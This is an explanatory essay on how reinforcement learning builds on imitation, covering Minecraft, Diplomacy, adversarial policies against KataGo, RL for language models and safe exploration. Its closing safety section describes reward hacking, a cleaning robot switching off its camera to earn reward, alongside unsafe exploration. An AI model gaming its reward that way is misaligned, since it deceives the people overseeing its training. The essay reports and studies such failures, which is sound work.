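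Minecraft illustrates the exploration problem. Players have to find raw materials and turn them into tools, and each tool lets them collect better materials. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) gave a learner ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, using a simulated mouse and keyboard at 20 actions per second. Proficient people usually need more than 20 minutes.

The first step is to get wood, which takes 60 attack actions in a row even when the player already faces a tree. A learner that attacked with probability one half at each step would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

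Videos of people playing are plentiful, but they don't record which keys the player pressed. Baker and colleagues paid people to play while software recorded their actions, and trained a network to infer each action from the images before and after it. Inferring an action this way is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later images show its effects. The researchers used the network to label 70,000 hours of online video, then trained a policy to imitate the labelled behaviour.

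The clone was a poor player. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. Yet it made reinforcement learning possible. The team rewarded each item on the way to the pickaxe and ran about 1.3 million episodes. Starting from random weights, the learner earned almost no reward and never learned to collect wood reliably. Starting from the clone, it earned about 13 points and got as far as building furnaces, but it did not learn to smelt iron in them. When the team first trained the clone further on videos of the opening minutes of play, reinforcement learning brought it to 25 points. These are its results alongside those of people with the same goal and time limit:

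| Item | People | Policy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | 57% | over 80% |
| Diamonds | 15% | almost 20% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 12% | 2.5% |

The policy outperformed these players at every step except the last. The players are only a stand-in for the demonstrators, the people in the online videos.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) links the success of the early-game videos to what they show, which is players consistently making crafting tables and simple tools in their first minutes. That cannot be the whole explanation, because another version of the clone, trained on paid players building a house, learned to make far more crafting tables. It made 213 times as many as the original clone, while the early-game version made only 2.5 times as many. Yet in preliminary tests, the early-game version was the better starting point for reinforcement learning. AlphaGo's search likewise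 worked better with the weaker policy network.

The KL penalty was again essential. Without it, progress stopped after about 100,000 episodes, with the learner still making basic wooden items. The likely reason is that skills needed late in the task earn no reward until the learner has mastered the early steps. Training on the early steps changes weights that the later skills also depend on, so without the penalty the learner loses those skills before they can earn a reward.

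*Interpretability in Action* (2024) describes STEVE-1, a later model that built on VPT and added the ability to follow written instructions. DreamerV3, a program by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, found diamonds without demonstrations by learning to predict the game and practising on its own predictions. But it played a simplified version in which a single command crafts an item, so its success does not show that a learner could do without demonstrations when it has to drag items with a mouse.

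### Diplomacy: agreeing with people who were not in the training games

More computation might eventually solve an exploration problem. But in a game that requires cooperation, even unlimited computation may not be enough, according to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, sound self-play methods converge to a strategy that does not lose on average against any opponent, whether or not that opponent plays like a human. Cooperation is different because it depends on conventions. Driving on the left is the best policy if everyone else does it, and the same is true of the right. A learner that practises with copies of itself will settle on one side and have no accidents, but it has an even chance of choosing the wrong side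 for the country where it will drive. With ten independent conventions of this kind, the chance of matching people on all of them is one in 1,024. Further practice with its copies only reinforces the learner's choices, even where they differ from people's.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Their units can support each other's moves, and a player without others' support rarely wins. In the no-press version, players can't exchange messages, so they must signal their intentions through their moves. DORA, an earlier program trained from scratch by self-play, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the seven-player game, it played well with copies of itself but badly with other players.

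A policy that starts from human games can still drift away from human conventions during self-play. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network on more than 150,000 human games and then improved it through self-play. The network moved away from those conventions, and Bakhtin and colleagues note that self-play made it stronger among other self-play programs but weaker among programs that imitated people.

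Their own program, Diplodocus, uses human play throughout training. Each simulated player seeks a high expected score, minus a KL penalty for departing from a clone of human players. The penalty is scaled by a number λ. Suppose one action has an expected score 5 percentage points higher than another. At λ = 0.1, this multiplies the clone's odds of choosing the better action by only about 1.6, so the player still largely follows human habits. At λ = 0.0001, it takes the better action practically every time. During search, Diplodocus models the other players as having various values of λ and chooses its own action with a very low one. It therefore predicts roughly human behaviour from the others, allowing for people avoiding the clone's worst blunders, and plays to win against them.

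Bakhtin and colleagues tested several ways of using human data. Each version used the same network design and played against a mixed group of programs. An average player would score 14.3%.

| Program | Use of human data | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point for self-play | 15% |
| DNVI-NPU | The same, with limits on drift in self-play | 20% |
| Diplodocus-High | KL penalty throughout, stronger version | 28% |
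| Diplodocus-Low | KL penalty throughout, weaker version | 29% |

They then entered four programs in a tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who did not know which player was the program. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error were large, and Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim to have shown that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The difference between Diplodocus-High, with 27%, and DORA, with 13%, is harder to attribute to chance, since each figure had a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points.

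In Diplomacy, the value of a move depends on how people will respond to it, so human data help determine which moves are good, as well as helping the learner find them.

### Go again: losing to a weak player

The guarantee for two-player games applies only once a strategy has converged, and no Go program's strategy has. KataGo, a leading open-source program that learns by self-play, is far stronger than any human in ordinary games. Yet *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports an attack that won more than 97% of games against it.

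The researchers trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. In the most effective attack, the adversary gets KataGo to surround a small group of stones with a chain that closes into a ring, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 points. The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats strong humans, but even a novice beats the adversary. An Elo rating cannot represent this cycle because it puts every player on a single scale.

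People can exploit the same weakness because the method doesn't require reading further ahead than KataGo. A player has to build the right shape and close it off gradually, often while KataGo plays elsewhere. A strong amateur on the research team learned to do this without a computer's help and won more than 90% of his games against a KataGo program on a public server.

KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to the program's training. This improved its defence, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a newly trained adversary still won 56% of games against the updated program. KataGo was running 65,536 simulations per move, about 40 times as many as AlphaGo Zero used in self-play. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and defence and a different type of network, and found new successful attacks against both, most of them variations on the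 ring.

AlphaStar's training had guarded against this kind of failure by including agents called exploiters, whose only task was to find weaknesses in the main agents. The main agents then practised against them. The Go results suggest that such practice can repair the weaknesses it finds without removing the underlying fault. More human games would probably not have helped KataGo much, since strong players rarely build these rings against each other. A learner trained by self-play can beat every earlier version of itself and still lack good responses to situations that none of those versions would create.

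### Are human data a ceiling?

David Silver and colleagues argued in 2017 that training a system to copy humans may limit how well it can perform. Silver and Richard Sutton extended the argument to AI in general in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They claim that systems are approaching the limit of what they can learn from human data in fields such as mathematics, programming and science, and that the data cannot contain discoveries people haven't yet made. They conclude that future systems should learn mainly by acting and observing the results. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach.

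The argument is largely right about pure imitation, although a copy can improve on its demonstrators by averaging out their errors or combining what different people know. It is a much weaker argument against starting from imitation. AlphaGo Master started from human games and beat the best human players. AlphaStar was penalized for departing from human play and still far outperformed its own imitation policy. Starting from human play can hold a learner back if the initial policy gives the best actions too little probability or if the penalty is too strong. In a large problem, though, a random initial policy usually gives good actions even less probability.

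AlphaProof, DeepMind's mathematics program and one of Silver and Sutton's own main examples, learned from both human demonstrations and experience. By their account, it began with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model that learned to reason without human examples of reasoning, started from a network trained on human text.

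Experience can also be scarce. Silver and Sutton propose rewards that come from the world, such as a student's exam results for a teaching system or carbon dioxide levels for a system that works on climate change. These rewards don't depend on a human judging each action. But AlphaGo Zero needed 4.9 million games, each with a result within minutes, and a student takes only a few exams a year. Without an accurate simulator, a learner in these fields has to learn far more from each attempt than AlphaGo Zero did.

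A different objection comes from the game Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that programs left to develop a language among themselves would almost certainly not arrive at English. Silver and Sutton can reply that the experience they have in mind includes dealing with people, from whom a system could learn English and other conventions. A system could learn this way, but people would have to put up with its mistakes in the meantime, whereas recorded demonstrations let it learn many of the same conventions before it interacts with anyone.

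## Do language models gain new abilities from reinforcement learning?

Developers train language models in roughly the same order as AlphaGo, with imitation before reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model learns by behavioural cloning to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) in human-written text. Supervised fine-tuning continues the imitation on a smaller set of good answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model's own answers when they pass a check, for example when a mathematical result is correct or a program passes its tests.

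The parallel with Go is imperfect because AlphaGo copied strong amateurs, while a language model copies writers of every skill level and some text written by other models. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Because a language model has no single demonstrator to surpass, most studies test more narrowly whether it can do anything after reinforcement learning that its base model could not.

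Language models also usually train without an opponent, so the task does not get harder as the model improves. After some training on a fixed set of problems, the model solves some on every attempt and still fails others on every attempt, and it learns little from either group.

The reward is often inexact as well. The rules of Go determine who won, but checking a model's final answer cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess, and nobody has an exact check for good writing.

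### How GRPO works

DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which most of the experiments in this dispute also use. For each question q, the model writes a group of G answers, o₁ to o_G. A program gives each answer a reward r_i, say 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

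If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26, so a correct answer gets more weight when it is rare.

GRPO uses the group's average as its baseline, whereas AlphaGo's designers took theirs from a value network. PPO, the older algorithm, also trains a separate value network, usually about as large as the language model. GRPO doesn't train one, but it needs more answers to each question because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, its advantage measures only how an answer compares with others to the same question.

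The model's weights θ then change so as to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\bigr)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

Here ρ_i is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. At the start of an update ρ_i is 1, so the gradient of the first term is A_i ∇log π(o_i | q) averaged over the group, which is REINFORCE with rescaled rewards. The update makes every token in a correct answer more probable, including those in useless steps, just as AlphaGo's update reinforced every move of a won game. Clipping removes the reward for raising a good answer's probability above 1 + ε times its old value, or for lowering a bad answer's below 1 − ε times its old value. The last term is a KL penalty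 for moving away from a reference model.

To train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its first reasoning model, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. Over 10,400 steps, that makes about 5.3 million answers, close to the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. The weight β on the penalty for moving away from the reference model was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from the base model in stages.

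### Questions that the model never gets right

If all the answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The question then contributes nothing to the update except through the KL penalty. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the chance that a group contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, it is

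$$1-(1-p)^G-p^G$$

With p = 0.001 and G = 16, the chance that all attempts fail is 0.999¹⁶, or 98.4%, so only 1.6% of groups provide any reward signal. That share rises to 15% at p = 0.01 and 81% at p = 0.1, peaks at p = 0.5, and falls again as the model approaches certainty. Self-play automatically keeps a Go program at this peak.

A question with p = 0.001 would have to come up about 63 times, on average, to produce one useful group, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through its training questions only 1.6 times. In practice, a model can learn to solve such a question only if training on other questions also raises its chances of solving this one.

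Some remedies save computation without making success more likely. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) stores answers with a nonzero advantage and waits until there are enough for a full update. Others bring demonstrations back. Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, put two solved examples in front of half the training questions at the start, and reduced that share to zero by the end. They tested this on Q, a programming language for financial databases that is rare in public code, starting from a model with extra pretraining on Q:

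| Training | Valid Q code | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| GRPO | 89.1% | 5.0% |
| GRPO with solved examples early on | 80.9% | 26.3% |

Plain GRPO mostly taught the model to write code that runs. Training it with examples let it solve five times as many problems in a test that included no examples. The examples do not always help, however. With another algorithm in place of GRPO, they raised accuracy on a word-sorting task from 20% to 67% but lowered it on a matrix task from 9% to 2%.

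### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without supervised fine-tuning. The company reasoned that people's written solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that led to them, so a model that copied them might explore less. The reward gave equal weight to reaching a correct result and to setting out the reasoning separately from the answer.

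On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both of these final scores are well above the average human contestant's. The model's answers also became longer, and it rechecked its steps more often. Accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length late in training, so some of the gain came from allowing longer answers.

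The rise from 15.6% to 77.9% shows how much reinforcement learning can do without a supervised stage, but not what it can do without demonstrations, because the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this text was the source of the plausible candidate solutions from which reinforcement learning could select.

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company began with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks followed, then more supervised training on a wider range of tasks, and finally reinforcement learning for both reasoning and general helpfulness. DeepSeek tested the model after each stage:

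| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese mathematics olympiad 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) | Codeforces programming rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 46.6% | 1,444 |
| R1 after the supervised start | 59.0% | 58.0% | 71.7% | 1,534 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 72.0% | 1,687 |
| After further supervised training | 78.1% | 77.3% | 78.1% | 1,746 |
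| Final R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 83.3% | 2,029 |

After the initial supervised training, the model followed instructions much better than R1-Zero (71.7% against 46.6%) but scored 19 points lower on AIME. Reinforcement learning then recovered 15 of those points and hardly changed instruction-following. The final model is easier to use than R1-Zero but not clearly better at mathematics. It leads on AIME by the equivalent of less than one of the exam's 30 problems and trails by nine points on the Chinese olympiad.

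To stop the model from mixing languages, DeepSeek also rewarded it for the share of its words that were in the intended language, which slightly reduced accuracy. Rewarding only correct results evidently does not make the reasoning readable, so readability has to be rewarded separately.

The table also shows a large gain from imitation. The base model shared by R1 and R1-Zero scored 15.6% at the start of R1-Zero's training, and R1's initial supervised training alone raised that to 59.0%. Imitating a few thousand examples therefore produced more than two-thirds of the gain that R1-Zero made over millions of attempts. But humans may not have written all the examples, since DeepSeek says it used reasoning discovered by R1-Zero to train other models.

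Starting with supervised training may also make a model's answers depend more on its written reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at successive points and made it answer at once. If the answer hardly changes, the model did not need the rest of the reasoning. When they trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle, accuracy rose, but on 19 of the 40 the answer came to depend less on the reasoning. Where the reasoning ended up mattering very little, a model trained to answer directly improved about as much. Training on a small number of good worked solutions before reinforcement learning largely fixed this. The models had at most 7 billion parameters and many of the puzzles were easy to solve without writing anything down, so the result may not carry over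 to R1. Still, it means that a longer chain of reasoning is, by itself, poor evidence that a model has learned to reason better.

### Did the base model already have the answers?

Yue, Chen and colleagues argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. They measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. When k is in the hundreds, a problem counts as solved even if only one of those attempts succeeds.

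Researchers compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems involving images. With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models did better, in some cases by nearly 30 percentage points. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9% at k = 128. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily.

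A model can improve and lose ground at the same time because the two measures reward different things. Suppose that a base model solves every problem in a set 1% of the time. After training, it solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half never:

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 45.0% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 50.0% |
| 64 | 47.4% | 50.0% |
| 128 | 72.4% | 50.0% |
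| 256 | 92.4% | 50.0% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at k = 69 attempts. The trained model is by far the better choice for getting one good answer, but the base model is better for someone who can make 256 attempts and check them reliably.

The result in this example depends heavily on the assumption that the trained model never solves the difficult half of the problems. If it still solved each of them once in 1,000 attempts, its pass@256 would be 61%, although its pass@1 would hardly change. A score at k = 256 cannot show whether training destroyed an ability or made it rarer.

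Yue and colleagues looked for other explanations of their result. The trained models' answers vary less than the base model's, so they raised the trained models' sampling temperature until the variety matched. This helped a little, but the base model stayed ahead. Six different algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, gave similar results. Sampling 32 answers per question in training instead of 8 improved pass@k slightly. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much worse, even though the penalty seemed to preserve rare skills in StarCraft and Minecraft. Yue and colleagues tested only one strength of penalty.

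Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, with weaker evidence, that every line of reasoning in the trained models already existed in the base models. On AIME 2024, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems, with 16 solutions to each.

Imitation, by contrast, did extend the range of problems the base model could solve. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to copy DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions clearly beat its base model at every k. Distillation, as this is called, is imitation learning with a better demonstrator. DeepSeek-R1 was itself produced by reinforcement learning on a much larger base model, so the comparison does not show where DeepSeek-R1's methods came from.

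### Evidence for new abilities

Some of the contrary evidence covers only values of k too small to settle the dispute. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters stayed well ahead of their base models as k rose to 16, the largest value tested, and takes this as a sign of new reasoning patterns. But in the invented example above, the trained model leads by 35 points at k = 16 and still trails its base model at k = 256.

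Training time may matter too. Cai and colleagues cite ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues examined mostly short runs, so their results don't show whether a model trained for longer would eventually overtake its base model.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives*. They invented four kinds of symbolic arithmetic that are unlikely to appear in pretraining data. In one, letters stand for digits in base 7, so FWD(ad) means 3 steps forward and BACK(ef) means 33 steps back. Their sum is BACK(ec), or 30 steps back. The researchers used GRPO to train models from three families on 12,800 problems that each needed only one operation, then tested them on 800 problems that needed two to five.

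The trained model solved 22.6% of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, where solving a problem means succeeding at least one time in eight. Its average success rate on the problems it solved was 60%. Zero successes in 128 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, so chance cannot explain a rise to 60%.

Wang and colleagues explain the jump by the way success rates multiply across steps. A model that performs each step correctly 30% of the time completes five steps with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises the rate per step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or 17%. Slightly more than doubling the success rate per step therefore raises the success rate for the whole task 69-fold. In their data, the product of the success rates for individual steps correlated closely with success on the full problem.

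By the same arithmetic, the base model would solve the five-step problem about once in 412 attempts. Yue and colleagues, who sampled up to 1,024 attempts in some tests, could count it as a problem the base model can already solve. Wang and colleagues stopped at 128 attempts, which would usually be too few to see a success. The two groups disagree more about how rare a success can be and still count as an ability than about what training does.

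Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about ordinary mathematics. The average training reward started near zero and rose sharply within 100 steps, so the models may have been learning the notation or the answer format as much as the arithmetic. The problems also break up into steps that can be trained separately. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations that they had already mastered.

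Cai and colleagues tried to move the limit. They sampled each training problem up to 256 times to find those that a model rarely or never solved. They fine-tuned the model on 20 to 43 worked solutions that a stronger model had written for such problems, and then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, pass@256 on three sets of mathematics problems was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models', whereas plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The models trained this way solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, but could no longer solve 38 other problems in as many attempts.

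This is good evidence that training that includes reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve, but it only weakly supports crediting reinforcement learning itself. Each round began with imitation of a stronger model, which Yue and colleagues had already found could do this by itself. The published comparison doesn't include a model trained only on the worked solutions, so it cannot separate the effect of imitation from that of reinforcement learning.

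The scores also look strangely low. Three of the five base models solved no AIME 2024 problems at pass@1, including one that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. A limit on answer length or a problem with the answer format could produce these zeros. Training that only taught a model to stay within the limit or use the right format would then seem to have given it a new ability.

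The results of plain reinforcement learning varied widely around their average. The method raised pass@256 in seven of the fifteen comparisons and lowered it in six. Qwen3-8B improved on all three problem sets, by up to 24 points, and did better than with the curriculum on two of them, while Llama-3.1-8B got worse on all three, by up to 18 points. The narrowing that Yue and colleagues found is therefore common but not universal, and it seems to depend on the base model.

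### Is a large k a fair test?

One objection to pass@k is that guessing can raise the score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would answer 23% of the problems correctly at k = 256 and 64% at k = 1,024. A model that could rule out most numbers would score higher still, even if it couldn't solve any of the problems.

Yue and colleagues therefore read solutions by hand. They checked the hardest AIME problems that each model solved and found that the base model had at least one sound solution to five of six, excluding an ambiguous case, and the trained model had one to four of six. On easier problems, the figures were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. The AIME sample is tiny, but guessing does not appear to give the base model much of an advantage. The programming results support this, because the base models caught up there too, even though a guess almost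 never passes a full set of software tests.

The choice of k is harder to defend. With enough attempts, a program that typed random characters would write out every proof, so "can produce a correct answer" means nothing without a limit on the number of attempts. Yue and colleagues reply that their limits are practical, and 256 attempts at a school mathematics problem are indeed feasible. But if a person solved a type of problem once in 256 attempts and couldn't tell which attempt was right, we would not normally say they knew how to solve it.

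Reliability is harder to distinguish from ability on long tasks. A model that succeeds at each step 30% of the time completes a 20-step task about once in 29 billion attempts. If training on single steps raises that rate to 90%, the model completes the task about one time in eight. The training has only made existing skills more reliable, but no realistic amount of sampling from the base model would match the result. Most of the problems used in this dispute have short solutions, so a few hundred attempts can make up for unreliable steps.

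Testing with a large k is a fair way to check whether training found solutions that the base model practically never produces, but not what a model can be relied on to do. In many short runs on mid-sized models, training made known solutions more frequent and lost some rare ones, as Yue and colleagues concluded. Wang and colleagues' results are enough to reject the more general claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its base model's practical reach. Neither study settles the question for a model such as R1-Zero, which was about twenty times larger than the largest model that Yue and colleagues tested.

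### Open mathematical problems

School and competition problems can show that a model beats the average contestant, but people have solved all of them. An open problem has no known human solution to copy. The research organisation Epoch AI used such problems in its FrontierMath Erdős set (September 2026), named after Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed hundreds of questions that others have worked on for decades. A model that correctly solves one surpasses its demonstrators in the strictest sense, because its solution contains something none of them had written down.

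Even a solution to an open problem needs some checking. A problem may be listed as open only because the list's maintainers don't know of a solution, and the model may be repeating one from an obscure paper. A proof may also combine known techniques that no one person happened to know, and the experiments with simulated experts suggest that a pure imitator can sometimes do this. Some problems also remain open because few people have tried them. In these last two cases the result is new, but it is weaker evidence of how far the model exceeds the best mathematicians.

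A solved problem also doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. A new model may differ from its predecessor in pretraining data, size, supervised examples and reinforcement learning all at once. It may also write much longer solutions, use software tools or make thousands of attempts, with a proof checker selecting the one that works. This kind of selection can also find a base model's very rare successes, as the pass@256 results show.

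The developer could separate these causes with an ablation, which means removing one part of the system and repeating the test. Here, a model would attempt the same open problems before and after reinforcement learning, with the same tools, checker and total computation. Matching the number of attempts would not be enough if the trained model writes much longer answers. Of the studies discussed here, DeepSeek's stage-by-stage results come closest to this design, but they cover problems that people had already solved and do not hold computation equal. Without such a comparison, a solution to an open problem is evidence about the whole system, including the people who chose the problem and checked the proof, and does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

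## Why does exploration become dangerous outside a game?

Reinforcement learning takes a policy beyond its demonstrator by having it try actions that the demonstrator rarely or never took. Outside a game, some of those actions do harm that can't be undone. A language model that gets a mathematics problem wrong in training earns no reward and moves on to the next one, but if a surgical robot learned the same way, its mistakes would injure people.

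### Unsafe exploration, reward hacking and harm after deployment

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warn in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that exploration can be dangerous because the learner takes actions whose consequences it does not understand well. Unsafe exploration is the harm that such actions cause during training.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gives the example of a robot that cleans offices. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but putting a wet mop into an electrical outlet is a very bad experiment. Even if the designers foresaw this and correctly gave it a large penalty in the reward, the robot would discover the penalty only by incurring it.

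Reward hacking comes from an error in the reward. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn that reward by switching off its camera. Harm after deployment occurs when a policy that has finished training meets conditions that its training did not include. For example, a robot that learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors might damage an office with them.

A single act can involve unsafe exploration, reward hacking and harm after deployment. Suppose a cleaning robot's wet mop cuts the power to its camera, so the robot sees no mess and collects its full reward. The first time, this is unsafe exploration. The training update then makes the robot more likely to do it again, which is reward hacking. If nobody notices before the robot goes on sale, customers suffer the harm after deployment. Correcting the reward would prevent the reward hacking and the harm to customers, but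 not the unsafe exploration. In systems that keep learning while in use, training and deployment are also no longer separate.

### Why Go hid the danger

At worst, a bad move in Go loses one simulated game, and the program starts another. AlphaGo's designers could even insert random moves on purpose. Amodei and colleagues make the same point about Atari games, where the worst outcome of a bad experiment is a lower score.

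The number of attempts matters as much as the harm each one can do. Suppose a policy has a 1 in 100,000 chance per episode of doing something disastrous. AlphaGo's reinforcement learning stage used 1.28 million episodes. Over that many, the policy would do something disastrous about 13 times on average, and the chance that it never did would be about 1 in 360,000. To keep the chance of it happening even once below 1%, the probability per episode would have to be lower than about 1 in 127 million. These figures assume that the probability stays constant, but training may raise or lower it.

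The sampling that lets a policy discover rare good moves also produces rare harmful actions. A penalty does little to prevent the first occurrence of such an action, because the learner estimates the policy gradient only from actions it has taken. AlphaGo played 128 games per round, so an action with a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in any one game would first occur after about 780 rounds on average. Until then, the gradient would contain no information about the penalty.

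### States with no way back

Many guarantees for reinforcement learning assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the learner can get from any state to any other by following a suitable policy. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes this informally as the assumption that any mistake can eventually be forgiven. The assumption fails for most physical systems, because the learner can't undo some mistakes, such as crashing a helicopter.

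Their alternative is to explore only with policies from which the learner could probably return. Let π_o be the policy used for exploring, and suppose that someone recalls the learner at a random time T, when it is in state S_T. The exploring policy is safe at level δ if there is a return policy π_r for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,\pi_o}\left[\mathbb{E}_{S_T,\pi_r}[B]\right]\ge\delta$$

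Here B is 1 if the learner gets back to its home state s₀ and 0 otherwise, and β is the learner's current belief about how the environment works. At δ = 0.9, a learner recalled without warning must have at least a 90% chance of getting home.

The belief matters because averaging over possible worlds can mislead a learner. Suppose the only way back is through a door that either always opens or never does, with equal probability. The chance of getting through is 50%, however many times the learner tries. A learner that averages the two cases will instead treat each attempt as an independent 50% chance, and calculate that ten attempts give it a 99.9% chance of getting through.

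Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They therefore used a stricter condition that is easier to check but rules out some safe policies. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could get trapped in craters.

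| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain (entropy) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The unrestricted rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least, so caution can increase how much a learner discovers when mistakes are permanent. Among the cautious rovers, however, those that took more risk learned more, and no policy met a requirement of 100%. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) obtains similar guarantees with less computation for a learner that starts with some states it knows to be safe.

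Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety requires only that the learner remain able to return, which protects its ability to continue but not the people around it. A delivery robot that knocks someone over and then drives home satisfies the definition. That is enough for a robot exploring an empty planet, but a robot in a hospital must also avoid harming people.

### A learner that has to try everything

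The rover had a map from orbit and information about what kind of terrain would trap it. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study what happens to a learner that cannot rule out any environment in advance. They consider learners that are guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal. In the strong form, this means that in every environment a computer could simulate, the learner's expected future reward eventually approaches the best possible from its current situation.

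The argument begins with a learner that has tried some course of action 1,000 times, always with poor results. An environment in which the 1,001st attempt brings maximum reward forever would have looked the same so far. The guarantee covers that environment too, so the learner has to try again. The same reasoning applies after every later attempt, so the learner tries every course of action infinitely often, as long as it keeps getting the opportunity.

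Suppose one of these courses of action has at least a 0.1% chance of destroying the learner each time. The chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most 37%, and the chance of surviving 10,000 is at most 0.005%. In the long run, the learner is certain to be either destroyed or "incapacitated", which Cohen and colleagues use to mean unable to reach any situation in which it could destroy itself. They compare an incapacitated learner to a hospital patient who isn't allowed a pen.

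The theorem assumes that the real environment has no "heaven", where the learner could get nearly maximal reward forever and stop exploring. The three existing designs the paper examines explore just as thoroughly without this assumption. The theorem also applies only to environments that never reset, which excludes a simulated game that restarts.

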